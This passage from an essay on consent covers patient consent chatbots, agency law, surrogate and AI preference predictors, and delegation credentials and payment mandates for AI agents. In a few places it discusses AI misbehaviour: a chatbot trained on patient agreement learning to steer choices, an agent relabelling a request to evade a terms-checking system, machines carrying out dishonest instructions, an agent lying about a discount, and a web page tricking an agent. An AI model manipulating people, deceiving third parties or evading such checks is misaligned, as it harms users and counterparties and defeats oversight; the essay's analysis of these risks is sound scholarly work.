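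It might even make refusing easier. The phone experiments suggest that people find it hard to say no in person, and a patient alone with a tablet has nobody to disappoint. But the experiments did not compare people with software, and the results for data-protection plans show that software can also pressure people. Much would depend on whether the patient believed her surgeon would read the conversation.

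Critics of such a system rightly object that a chatbot can state a false risk as fluently as a true one, and that a patient cannot tell the difference. They also rightly point out that the surgeon needs to know he has permission before he cuts. If a colleague has talked to the patient, he can ask that colleague whether she seemed confused or frightened. A transcript does not show him her face, though it does record exactly what she was told, which a signed form does not. It would be sensible for the surgeon to read the record and speak to her himself before operating. He would then have better evidence of her consent than many surgeons have now, and he would remain answerable for acting on it.

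Researchers could compare a chatbot, a simplified form and a clinician by testing what patients understand afterwards. Better scores would be a benefit, especially since many cancer patients misunderstand the trials they join. But a comprehension test measures only one condition for valid consent. A patient can answer every question correctly and still be under someone else's control when she decides, as Rebecca was when she handed the robber her wallet.

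To explain an operation well or steer a patient's choice effectively, a chatbot has to know what she already believes and cares about. o3 had this information in the conditions where it most clearly outperformed human persuaders. Suppose a woman considering a hernia operation that she could safely postpone tells the chatbot that she dreads becoming a burden on her daughter. The chatbot explains the risks accurately and checks that she has understood them, but it also keeps returning to how soon she will be able to manage on her own. By the end, she knows more about the operation than most patients do, and she is more likely to agree to it than after an equally accurate conversation that did not dwell on her worry about her daughter.

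Mentioning her daughter is not wrong in itself, because independence may be her best reason for having the operation. By Kiener's test, the hospital could justify the emphasis to her if the chatbot would have given as much emphasis to a worry that counted against surgery, but not if its purpose was to get more patients to agree. Training could give it that purpose without anyone intending it, because a system rewarded whenever patients agree could learn to find the worry that persuades each of them.

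A trial could detect such steering by randomly assigning patients to one of two versions of the chatbot that give the same facts, only one of which is also designed to increase agreement. If both groups understand the operation equally well but more patients agree to it in one group, the difference measures how much that design affected their decisions. Hospitals could reduce the risk by letting the chatbot explain the operation but having a person ask for consent a day or two later, when any temporary effect of the conversation has had time to fade.

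Ana's travel agent needs similar limits when it asks her brother for his passport details, because it can finish the booking only if he agrees. It should tell him which company will receive the details and why, and make refusing as easy as agreeing. If he declines, it should tell Ana instead of trying a more persuasive message.

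## Consent given through a human representative

If Ana had asked a human travel agent to book the weekend in Lisbon, established rules, known as agency law, would determine which of his agreements bound her. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out these rules for the United States. *Authority of Agents*, from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, gives a version for international contracts. Both call the representative an agent.

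### A buyer who exceeds a price limit

Nora runs a bakery and asks her friend Felix to buy her a second-hand oven for no more than 5,000 euros. A dealer named Petra wants 5,600 for a good one. Felix tells Petra that he is buying it for Nora, and signs a contract at that price. Does Nora have to pay?

Nora consents through Felix if he has actual authority, which she creates by saying or doing something that he reasonably understands as her agreement that he act for her. Authority is express if she states it and implied if he can infer it from the task or their past dealings. Under UNIDROIT's rules, it also covers whatever is necessary to achieve her purpose, unless she has said otherwise. A shipmaster whose damaged ship has to stop for repairs may move an urgent cargo to another ship without asking its owner, and Felix may agree a delivery date that Nora never mentioned. But he can't infer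 permission to spend 5,600 euros from an instruction to spend at most 5,000. If she had said "around 5,000" and had accepted similar overspending before, he might reasonably have believed that she would accept this too, and the contract would bind her.

As things stand, Felix lacked actual authority, so the contract binds neither Nora nor Petra. Felix must pay Petra enough to put her in the position she would have been in if he had had authority. If she can now get only 5,300 euros for the oven, he owes her 300. He owes her nothing if she knew, or should have known, that he was exceeding his limit.

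The result changes if Nora gave Petra reason to think that Felix could agree to the price. Perhaps she once told Petra that Felix buys all her equipment, and mentioned no limit. Felix would then have apparent authority, and Nora would have to pay the full 5,600 euros. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the representative reasonably believes, and apparent authority on what the third party reasonably believes. In both cases, the belief must be traceable to the principal, so Felix's own assurance to Petra would not be enough.

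Apparent authority protects Petra because she has only outward signs to go by, which is much the same reason that courts enforce unread online terms. Nora has to pay the 5,600 euros even though she never agreed to pay that amount, because the rule places the loss on the person who created the misleading impression.

If Felix never mentions Nora and Petra has no reason to suspect that he is acting for anyone, UNIDROIT's rules bind only Felix and Petra. Nora may still have to pay under the American rules, because a hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that give her representative less authority than a third party who knew about the principal would reasonably have expected.

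### Approving the purchase afterwards

Nora can also ratify the contract, which means approving it afterwards. Paying Petra's bill without objection would be enough under UNIDROIT's rules. The contract then binds Nora and Petra as though Felix had had authority from the start. Nora has to accept all of it, so she can't keep the oven and approve only 5,000 euros of the price.

DeMott explains in *Ratification* that to ratify an agent's act, the principal must know all the material facts and approve a specific act. She discusses *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's accident claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates clients. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the money, but the court held that his actions did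 not clearly show that he had ratified it.

Ratification could be unfair to Petra, because Nora could look for a cheaper oven before deciding whether to approve the deal. UNIDROIT's rules therefore let Petra set a reasonable deadline. If she did not know about the limit when she signed, and had no reason to, she can also refuse to be bound before Nora ratifies.

Nora may be unable to ratify what Felix did if he kept quiet about her. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant*, an English case whose facts appear in Chest of Books' *Story Case*, a corn merchant, Roberts, was to buy wheat at a set price for himself and a firm. He could not get it at that price, so he paid more and bought in his own name. The House of Lords held in 1901 that the firm could not ratify the purchase because Roberts had not claimed to be acting for it. The High Court of Australia applied the same rule in 1907.

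Ratification works well for deciding who pays for a purchase, but it is a poor model for consent to being touched. A patient who wakes up and approves of an operation that nobody had permission to perform can forgive the surgeon and decide not to sue, but she cannot retroactively give him permission to operate.

### What Felix owes Nora

Felix owes Nora loyalty, care and obedience. Loyalty means acting for her benefit, so he may not take a commission from Petra unless Nora consents. Under the American Law Institute's rules, her consent counts only if Felix acts in good faith, tells her every fact that would reasonably affect her judgement unless she already knows it or does not want to know it, and otherwise deals fairly with her. She can consent to a particular deal or a specified type of deal, but not to disloyalty in general. The law requires much fuller consent to a representative's conflict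 of interest than to his ordinary work.

Care means using reasonable skill and effort, for example by checking that the oven heats up. According to a judgment that swarblaw quotes, a principal bargains for "disinterested skill, diligence, and zeal". Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority given. If the contract binds Nora only because of apparent authority, Felix has still disobeyed her, and she can try to recover the extra 600 euros from him.

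Nora can generally withdraw Felix's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, and the withdrawal takes effect once he has notice of it. Petra may keep relying on his authority until she knows, or should know, that it has ended. Felix's authority also ends if circumstances change so much that he should realise Nora would no longer want the purchase, for instance because the bakery has burned down.

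### Transmitting, choosing and predicting

Whether Felix may pass the job to someone else depends on what Nora asked him to do. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, a Chinese museum asks a London art dealer to buy a particular piece of Greek pottery at an auction in Germany. The dealer may appoint someone in Germany to bid for it. But if the museum relies on him to pick the best piece, he must buy it himself and may use a substitute only to send it on. A substitute can never have more authority than the dealer had.

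In the first version of the example, the museum has already decided what to buy, and the person at the auction conveys its decision. In the second, the dealer chooses within limits. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu describes this kind of delegation as a bounded transfer of discretion that the principal can revise or revoke. A person can also predict what someone else would choose without having received a decision or any authority from her.

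A mistake has different consequences in each case. If a messenger misreports Nora's offer, she has not made the offer he reported, although she may be liable if she led the seller to rely on him. If Felix picks an oven for 4,900 euros that she would not have chosen, she still has to pay for it, because she left the choice to him. If a neighbour signs for an oven in her name without being asked, Nora has not agreed to the purchase unless she ratifies it, even if the neighbour correctly predicted that she would love the oven.

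### Patients who cannot decide

A representative's authority normally ends when the principal loses capacity, but a written document can keep it in force or make it begin at that point. People use such documents to appoint someone to make medical decisions for them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when they face key medical decisions.

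Doctors and relatives should first follow what the patient said while she was competent, ideally in a document giving instructions for future care (an advance directive). If she left no usable instructions, they turn to substituted judgment and try to make the decision she would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into the factual question of what she would have decided and the moral claim that the answer should settle her treatment. If nobody knows enough about her values to answer the factual question, or if she was never competent, doctors and relatives choose what is in her best interests.

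An advance directive conveys the patient's own decision, though it is often too vague to settle a particular case. A representative she appointed chooses for her and is usually instructed to predict what she would have wanted. If she appointed nobody, most American states direct doctors to her next of kin in a fixed order. Her daughter's agreement may then make an operation lawful, but the daughter's authority comes from the state. UNIDROIT's rules apply only when the principal chose to have a representative, so they exclude this kind of authority.

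### How well relatives predict

Relying on relatives makes most sense if they know what the patient would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) discuss their 2006 review of 16 studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and the people who would decide for them separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right about 68 per cent of the time. Representatives chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

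A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, lists results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent agreement, with a median of 71. In one of the studies it covers, people who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which planning for future care did not reliably improve people's knowledge of their partners' wishes.

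Representatives can score highly for accuracy overall and still miss most refusals. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, representatives were right in 96 per cent of their predictions when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But only five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and their representatives identified just one of them. Predicting "yes" for every patient would have been slightly more accurate overall, but would have missed every refusal.

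Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and does not want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the patient's character or beliefs, yet it was right in 78.5 per cent of the cases they compared, while the patients' representatives were right in 78.4 per cent.

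Surrogates may also be guided by their own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that participants wanted to respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept.

### A model of the patient

These results led ethicists to propose a patient preference predictor, a statistical tool that would estimate what a patient wants from the preferences of similar people. Critics objected that a person's age, sex or religion is a poor basis for a decision that should reflect her own values. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training a language model on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, blog posts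 and medical records. Doctors and relatives could ask this "digital psychological twin" which treatment she would want.

Nobody has yet built and fully tested such a model for medical decisions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time and did better than the participants' partners. The most personal version used survey answers about preferences, not the participants' own writing. As in the stroke study, the overall score does not show how well the models identified people who wanted the less common option.

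In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply to their critics by citing a study in which language models answered survey questions as about 1,000 real people, based on a two-hour interview with each. The models matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later.

That figure may be weaker evidence about individuals than it seems. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that guessing the average answer for everyone beat the language models in all four of the other datasets they examined. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and more than half of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. The model captured only about a tenth of the stable differences specific to particular questions,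 while people's own earlier answers captured 58 per cent. Two models trained further on human answers captured less than before. Ahn and colleagues used survey questions and experiments, not decisions about life support, but their result is worrying for medicine because the patients who most need a personal model are those with unusual wishes, whom it is most likely to get wrong.

Marchegiani (2026) presents a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages show what she would want, her family should read them, because a date or an obvious joke may change their meaning. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training data and may express the result in her style. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search for relevant statements and show them word for word with their dates and sources.

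This proposal is safer, though the dilemma leaves out a common case in which a person's writings contain many weak clues and no clear statement. A model might combine hundreds of remarks that no relative would have time to read. But Ahn and colleagues' findings give little reason to think that current methods do this well. Earp and colleagues' own example of a useful answer is an email that a search could have found. In it, a man wrote in 1990 that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was.

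The records may also misrepresent some patients. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalised patients. Other critics point out that people present a polished version of themselves on social media, and that families may feel unable to argue with a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss future care with doctors, that patients should decide which data the model uses, and that its predictions should only be advisory. Of the 26 people interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, all of whom had made decisions for patients, 21 supported using predictors, but a common view was that the people making the decisions should control how they are used. Some feared that hospitals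 would use the predictions to deny expensive care.

### Whether an accurate prediction is consent

Even if these problems disappeared and a model predicted every patient's choice correctly, a surgeon would still have to ask a patient who was awake and competent. If he operated because the model predicted that she would agree, she could complain that he never asked her, even if she would have said yes. On the theories described earlier, consent is either a mental state of waiving a claim or a communication of that waiver, and a prediction that she would waive her claim is neither.

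Funer and Hempeler make a similar point by quoting the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "*performative*, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs a directive exercises her authority, while a prediction only provides evidence of what she would do. If she is unconscious, that evidence may be an excellent reason to operate. Doctors are then justified because they are treating her as well as they can by her own standards, but this justification no longer applies once she wakes up and can answer.

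*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, relates disagreement about models that predict patients' treatment preferences to two ideas of autonomy. Autonomy as sovereignty requires the patient to form and express a decision, while autonomy as authenticity requires only that her treatment fit her preferences. An accurate model could serve authenticity, but consent is an exercise of sovereignty.

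Earp and colleagues want the model to identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if weakness or irrational fear would have led her to choose differently. If she would have refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, the model should report that the treatment fits those values. That may be a sensible way to care for an unconscious patient, but it takes prediction further from consent. If she were competent, her refusal would stand however irrational it was, so the model may recommend treatment that she would have refused.

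A prediction can play a part in valid consent if the patient agrees to its use. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they would rather have a relative or a statistical tool decide. A patient who chooses the tool has authorised a procedure, much as Nora authorised Felix to choose an oven, and a mistaken prediction may still fall within what she agreed to. Others propose using a model to draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent. If she reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, the decision is hers even though the model wrote the first version.

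### Choices that need the person's own agreement

Some agreements have no effect unless the person makes them herself. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a representative's performance of an act that cannot be delegated does not count as the principal's. Sex and marriage are the usual examples, but they differ in how much a representative can do.

A few legal systems allow proxy weddings, such as for soldiers abroad, in which a stand-in speaks the vows. The soldier has already chosen whom to marry, so the stand-in only transmits the decision. Parents who arrange a marriage may do nearly all the choosing, but the couple must still agree to it themselves. One reason is that spouses promise each other lasting companionship and care, which nobody else can provide on their behalf, so the promise means little unless they make it themselves.

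Consent to sex has to continue for as long as the sex does, because either person may withdraw it at any moment. If a woman authorises a friend to agree for her, the friend can tell a partner what she wants, but the friend's "yes" doesn't determine whether she consents. That depends on her own willingness at the time.

This does not explain why a representative may agree to surgery for an unconscious patient but nobody may agree to sex for her. The difference seems to be that surgery can benefit her while she is unconscious, for example by saving her life, whereas sex is good for a person only if she takes part willingly. A representative who agreed to sex for her while she was unconscious would therefore not be serving any interest of hers.

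People can hand over many other decisions, but the limits are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that since 2018 American rules have let people who give blood for a study authorise its use in any future research. A patient's request that her doctor decide for her is easier to accept if she can revoke it. Nobody can validly agree to become a slave or to join a medical trial with no right to leave. The encyclopedia adds that philosophers still need a theory to explain which rights people cannot give up.

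Dementia makes the limits harder to apply. A husband with authority over his wife's medical care can agree to her hip operation, but he cannot agree on her behalf to sex with himself, which only her own willingness could permit. On Bromwich and Millum's account of competence, she may still be able to give permission, since waiving a claim requires only the capacity to value things. Her husband would have to pay close attention to whether she wants him there, and stop if she seems reluctant or confused about who he is.

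## How users pass authority to AI agents

When Felix offered to buy the oven for Nora, Petra had only his word and whatever Nora had told her. A website that receives an order from an AI agent may have even less information, because the order need not show who sent the agent or what limits they set. Engineers have designed digital records to supply these details, but the records can prove much more about what a user approved than about whether the user understood it.

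### Access scopes and delegation credentials

The most familiar of these records is the access scope. OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites use, lets a person give one service access to her account at another without sharing her password. For instance, she can let a calendar app read her bookings at an airline. The app receives a token, which works like a key, and the token's scope lists what the app may do. The scope is evidence that someone who was logged in to her account approved that kind of access. But it usually doesn't limit the purpose of that access, so the app could read her bookings to plan her week or to guess how much she earns.

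*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential for websites that combines a token identifying the user, a token identifying the agent, and a delegation token authorising the agent to act for the user within stated limits. The user digitally signs the delegation token with a secret key, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the token.

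The agent's token can also list what the agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent on a telemedicine site. The site gives the agent the patient's whole record, including a video assessment the agent cannot process. The agent suggests a diagnosis anyway, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use all the available information. If the token had listed this limitation, the site could have had a human review the video.

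In a purchase, the credential would resemble a signed letter from Nora stating that Felix may spend up to 5,000 euros. Petra could read the limit instead of relying on impressions. But the letter would not prove that Nora had read it before signing, or that she would want the oven Felix chose. The digital credential doesn't prove these things either. It also creates a privacy risk, since the company that verifies the user's identity may be able to track her agent across services.

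### A purchase made while the user is away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which came from Google, applies the same idea to shopping. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an authentication standards body, is drawing on AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard to develop common rules for payments by agents. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user authorises purchases by signing mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. An open mandate sets limits for a future order, and a closed mandate approves a finished one.

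The worked example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an order for gold limited-edition trainers costing $199. Suppose that Ana wants them but will be at work when they go on sale:

1. Ana tells her shopping agent what she wants. AP2 leaves it to the agent's developer to decide how the agent works out what she means.
2. The agent repeats its understanding back to her and drafts open mandates, which name the shoe, the size, the shop and a maximum price.
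3. A "trusted surface", a screen whose software contains no language model, shows Ana the limits. She confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They work only with her agent's own key, and in the example the open Checkout Mandate expires after an hour.
4. Ana leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop sends back a signed checkout listing the item, the price, the delivery method and a 30-day return policy.
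5. The agent signs closed mandates for this checkout and attaches the open ones that Ana approved.
6. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment token for the order.
7. The shop checks the order against her limits and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts from the shop and its payment processor.

If Ana were present, she would see the finished order and approve it herself. The shop can also require her to do so if it is unsure what she wants, for instance because her mandate does not name a specific product.

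These records are strong evidence that the order met the limits in the mandate and that nobody altered the order or the mandate afterwards. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary software checks the order. Everything in the cart must match something the user allowed. If Ana's agent had booked the weekend in Lisbon this way, a separately listed insurance policy would have made the order fail.

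A non-refundable fare could have passed, however, because AP2's built-in limits on a checkout cover only the items and the shop. Ana's mandate for the trainers does not mention returns, so the same shoes with no right of return would also have met it. Developers can add other kinds of limit, but only if someone anticipates the need for them.

The mandates do not show that Ana understood what she approved. AP2 relies on the trusted surface to obtain informed consent, but a person can approve a list of limits with her fingerprint as thoughtlessly as she ticks a box. In one version of the system, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user's and may also run the trusted surface. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for Ana's agreement, which is weaker evidence if she later disputes the order with that provider.

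The mandates also don't show that Ana wanted this particular purchase. She permitted any order within her limits, much as Nora left the choice of oven to Felix. If Ana understood those limits, her consent is valid even if the shoes disappoint her.

### Records of how an agent read the terms

Before using another service, an agent may also have to accept its terms. Kadaboina once built a system that recorded exactly which version of a consumer technology company's terms each user had accepted, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Kadaboina's *Anumati* (2026) therefore distinguishes proof of acceptance, which shows that someone agreed to a document, from proof of adherence, which shows that an agent checked the relevant clause each time it acted.

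Under this proposal, an agent marks each clause of the terms as understood or not, and can dispute any of them. The service then blocks the functions that a disputed clause governs and leaves the others available. People who click "I agree" rarely get this choice. Before each action, the agent records the clause it consulted and its reasons for going ahead or stopping. The agent must review the terms again if the service changes them, if the agent starts working for someone else, or if its model or tools change, because a different model might read the same clause differently.

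Kadaboina demonstrated the system with a marketing agent that used a data-analysis service. The service's terms prohibited combining customers' data to profile their behaviour. The system stopped a request labelled as behavioural profiling and allowed one labelled as statistical analysis. But the marketing agent supplied the labels, so a dishonest agent could have relabelled the first request. Kadaboina acknowledges that nobody verifies an agent's claim to have understood a clause.

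Such a record could still help settle a dispute, because a company can't easily claim ignorance of a clause its agent marked as understood. But the record shows only how software read the terms. If Ana's agent went through every clause of a travel site's conditions, she would know no more about them than before, whether or not contract law bound her to them.

### Rules and goals

Before any of these systems can enforce Ana's wishes, something has to turn her words into limits. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are easy to check, but whether the seats are "close" is not.

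South and colleagues argue that instructions in ordinary language are too imprecise to be the only safeguard, because people and models may disagree about what counts as, say, "sensitive data". They propose that a language model translate the instruction into exact rules for the user to correct and approve. For example, a user might write that an agent may open the folders for a project but not the financial ones. The model would list the permitted folders, and ordinary software would then block the agent from opening any others, even if a malicious web page tricked it into trying. The user could still overlook a mistake in the list, particularly if it is long. But once she has checked it, the list is much better evidence of what she authorised than her original sentence.

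The form of an instruction can also affect what people are willing to ask for. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants had a machine report die rolls for them and earned more money when it reported higher numbers. Some gave it explicit rules about what to report for each roll. Others chose examples for it to learn from, or set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People asked for more cheating when they set a goal or chose examples than when they spelled out rules. In further experiments with instructions in ordinary language, machines were far more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest requests.

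A participant who set the goal to profit shares responsibility for the machine's lie because she had good reason to expect it, even though she never told the machine to lie. A broad goal is weaker evidence that a user accepted cheating when cheating is not the obvious way to achieve it. If Ana asks for the lowest possible fare and her agent falsely claims a student discount, she may be horrified. Her instruction alone does not show whether she was willing to cheat or trusted the agent to be honest.

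Even if Ana explicitly asked for the student fare, the lie would still be wrong. She can let an agent spend her money, but she cannot waive the airline's claim not to be deceived. Requiring her to approve the agent's methods as well as its goal would at least make it harder for her to benefit from a lie she had not asked for.

### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, classify delegation by the limits that a user places on it:

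- **Full:** the agent may do anything the user may do. For example, Ana gives an agent complete control of her email account.
- **Scoped:** the agent may perform only certain acts or use certain resources. A company lets an agent edit its proposals but not its budgets.
- **Conditional:** the authority lasts only while some condition holds. An employee's agent may read her email only inside the company network. A time limit, such as the one on Ana's mandate, is a special case.
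- **Depth-bounded:** the user limits how many times agents may pass the authority on. At a depth of zero, the agent must do the job itself. At a depth of one, it may use a second agent, but the second may not use a third.
- **Group:** several people must approve. An agent may book a trip for Ana and her brother only once both have agreed.

A user can combine several of these forms of delegation. Full delegation is the easiest to set up, but it is poor evidence that the user agreed to any particular act. Group delegation would help with the brother's passport details, since Ana's approval cannot replace his.

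Ibrahim and Li focus on limiting which resources an agent can reach, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. This is a practical way to prevent damage, but consent also depends on how the agent uses those resources. If Ana lets an agent read her calendar to find a free weekend, she has not agreed to let it use the medical appointments in it to choose her insurance.

### When one consent covers another act

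A lawsuit over Facebook's tag suggestions raised a similar problem. The feature scanned photographs and suggested who was in them, and it allegedly stored data about people's faces without the consent that Illinois law requires. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, use the case to illustrate a formal model of consent for people and software. They represent each consent as a list:

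⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩

Here *G* gives consent, *R* receives it, *N* is the set of terms they agree on, *g* is *R*'s stated goal, and *t* is the act. In the example, a user permits Facebook to scan a photograph to suggest a tag. Storing data about her face is a different act, so it remains forbidden.

The model has no general rule for deriving one consent from another. If the receiver, the act, the goal or the terms change, the result is a new consent, so permission for one act covers a second only if the agreed terms also authorise the second. The same applies when Facebook passes a photograph to another company, because that company is a different receiver.

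This strictness makes sense for new purposes and new recipients, but less sense for steps that the permitted act requires. For example, Facebook has to copy a photograph into memory to scan it, and nobody would expect it to ask separately for permission to do that. UNIDROIT's rule for human representatives, which extends their authority to whatever their task requires, handles such steps better.

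The model also ties permission to its purpose. Facebook normally has to commit itself to the stated goal, so it violates the consent if it scans the photograph and never suggests a tag. This rule would forbid a company from using tagging as a pretext for scanning, but it would also treat Facebook as violating the consent if the photograph showed only a landscape.

### Chains of agents

Ana's travel agent might ask one agent to book the flights and another to find a hotel. Each should receive no more authority than it needs, and never more than the travel agent has. The flight agent would get the dates, the destination and part of the 600 euros, but no permission to book a hotel.

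Narrower limits at each step do not always keep total spending within the user's limit. If the flight agent and the hotel agent can each spend 350 euros, both limits are below Ana's, but together they allow 700, which exceeds hers, so something has to track the total. AP2 guards against a similar mistake by a single agent, which may not present another open mandate until it receives notice that the previous one was rejected. But the current version does not cover passing mandates from one shopping agent to another.

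Agents can also check their limits with each other. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies by stating exactly what it thinks it is allowed to read, such as the supplier names and total amounts in one year's transactions. The user or the first agent then approves the statement. If only the first agent approves it, the two agents may share a misunderstanding that the user would have noticed.

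*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) examines how information about consent gets lost along chains of robots. In one scenario, a householder tells a robot to "keep the house tidy". It asks a second robot to clean the kitchen, and the second has a third dispose of expired food. Each robot's interpretation may be reasonable, but most people would not expect tidying to include throwing their things away. In another scenario, a patient agrees to a robot nurse's help with "daily care". The nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver her medicine, and the pharmacy robot has a bedside robot give it to her three hours later. The bedside robot has no information about the conversation in which she agreed or the preferences she mentioned.

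Haklidir suggests a score for deciding when a robot should ask again. In the hospital example, the score is:

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × chain length + 0.2 × ambiguity

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. For the medicine they are 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a score of 0.495. That exceeds the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient again. Moving her pillow scores only 0.215, so the robot can go ahead.

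The numbers are illustrative, and hospitals would have to set their own. Adding these quantities together is also a problem, because ambiguity contributes at most 0.2. A quick and easily reversible act can therefore fall below the threshold even if it is completely unclear whether the patient agreed to it. Haklidir's design also keeps a list of permitted acts, which seems closer to what consent requires. In the example, the list does not include giving medicine.

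The role of delay is also debatable. In the model by Apeiron and colleagues, consent does not weaken with time. If a parent lets her child borrow the car and then goes to sleep, the permission still stands. This is right, but a longer delay makes it more likely that something relevant has changed. A robot that gives medicine three hours after a patient consents has a reason to check with her, even though her consent has not expired.

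People supervising a chain of AI agents may not notice that it has gone wrong. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of 30 experts, that a supervisor may see only the final result and miss the important event in an earlier subtask. Another company may hold the logs the supervisor needs. Fuller logs would help, but a medical agent's logs could expose intimate information about patients.

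### When withdrawal does not reach the last agent

Suppose Ana cancels the trip at noon. Her own agent stops immediately, but the hotel agent it engaged an hour earlier still holds a token valid until evening. As Ibrahim and Li point out, a token's contents are fixed once it is issued. A hotel website that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept the booking.

One remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly, as AP2 recommends for open mandates. Another is to look up the agent's authority each time it acts. Ibrahim and Li propose doing this with a shared record of who has delegated what to whom. In their example, Bob authorises an agent for an hour. The agent can read a folder only while that authority lasts and its session remains within the right part of the organisation. This works well inside one company, but the design depends on a central system that all the agents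 can consult.

Ana's agents may belong to several companies with no such system. *AAP* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, would send notice of a withdrawal between organisations within a limited time. An agent could still act before the notice reached it.

If the hotel agent makes the booking at one minute past noon, after Ana has withdrawn her permission, the hotel could not have known that she had withdrawn it. For purchases, it is reasonable to protect a seller who had no notice, as the law does when a principal dismisses a human representative. Ana can then seek the money from whoever failed to pass on her message.

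Compensation is a poorer remedy when a robot touches someone who has changed her mind. Whatever the score, Haklidir would require the robot to get fresh consent directly from a human for acts that cannot be undone, including physical contact with a vulnerable person. The bedside robot can do this more easily than the hotel agent because the patient is there to ask.

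## Whether an AI agent's agreement binds its user

If Ana's AI travel agent presses "Accept and pay" on a booking site, contract law determines whether she owes the price and has to follow the site's terms. Data-protection law determines whether the site may use her personal data in ways that require consent. The site may also have rules about who can use it, so the agent may need the site's permission as well as Ana's. Ana may therefore owe the fare even if the site has no valid consent to track her and never allowed AI agents to shop there.

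### Contracts that no human reviewed

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute adopted by every US state except New York, allows software to form contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the programs' actions or reviewed the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form a contract, as when someone buys from an online shop.

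A contract normally requires both sides to intend an agreement, and programs have no obvious intentions. The drafters wrote in their official comments that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to include them. A court would therefore probably treat Ana's travel agent as an electronic agent, even though nobody programmed it to choose that trip.

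Section 14 only prevents Ana from arguing that there is no contract because no human reviewed it. The site must still show that the click counts as hers. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, under the comments, includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly recognises contracts made by software if the software's act is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

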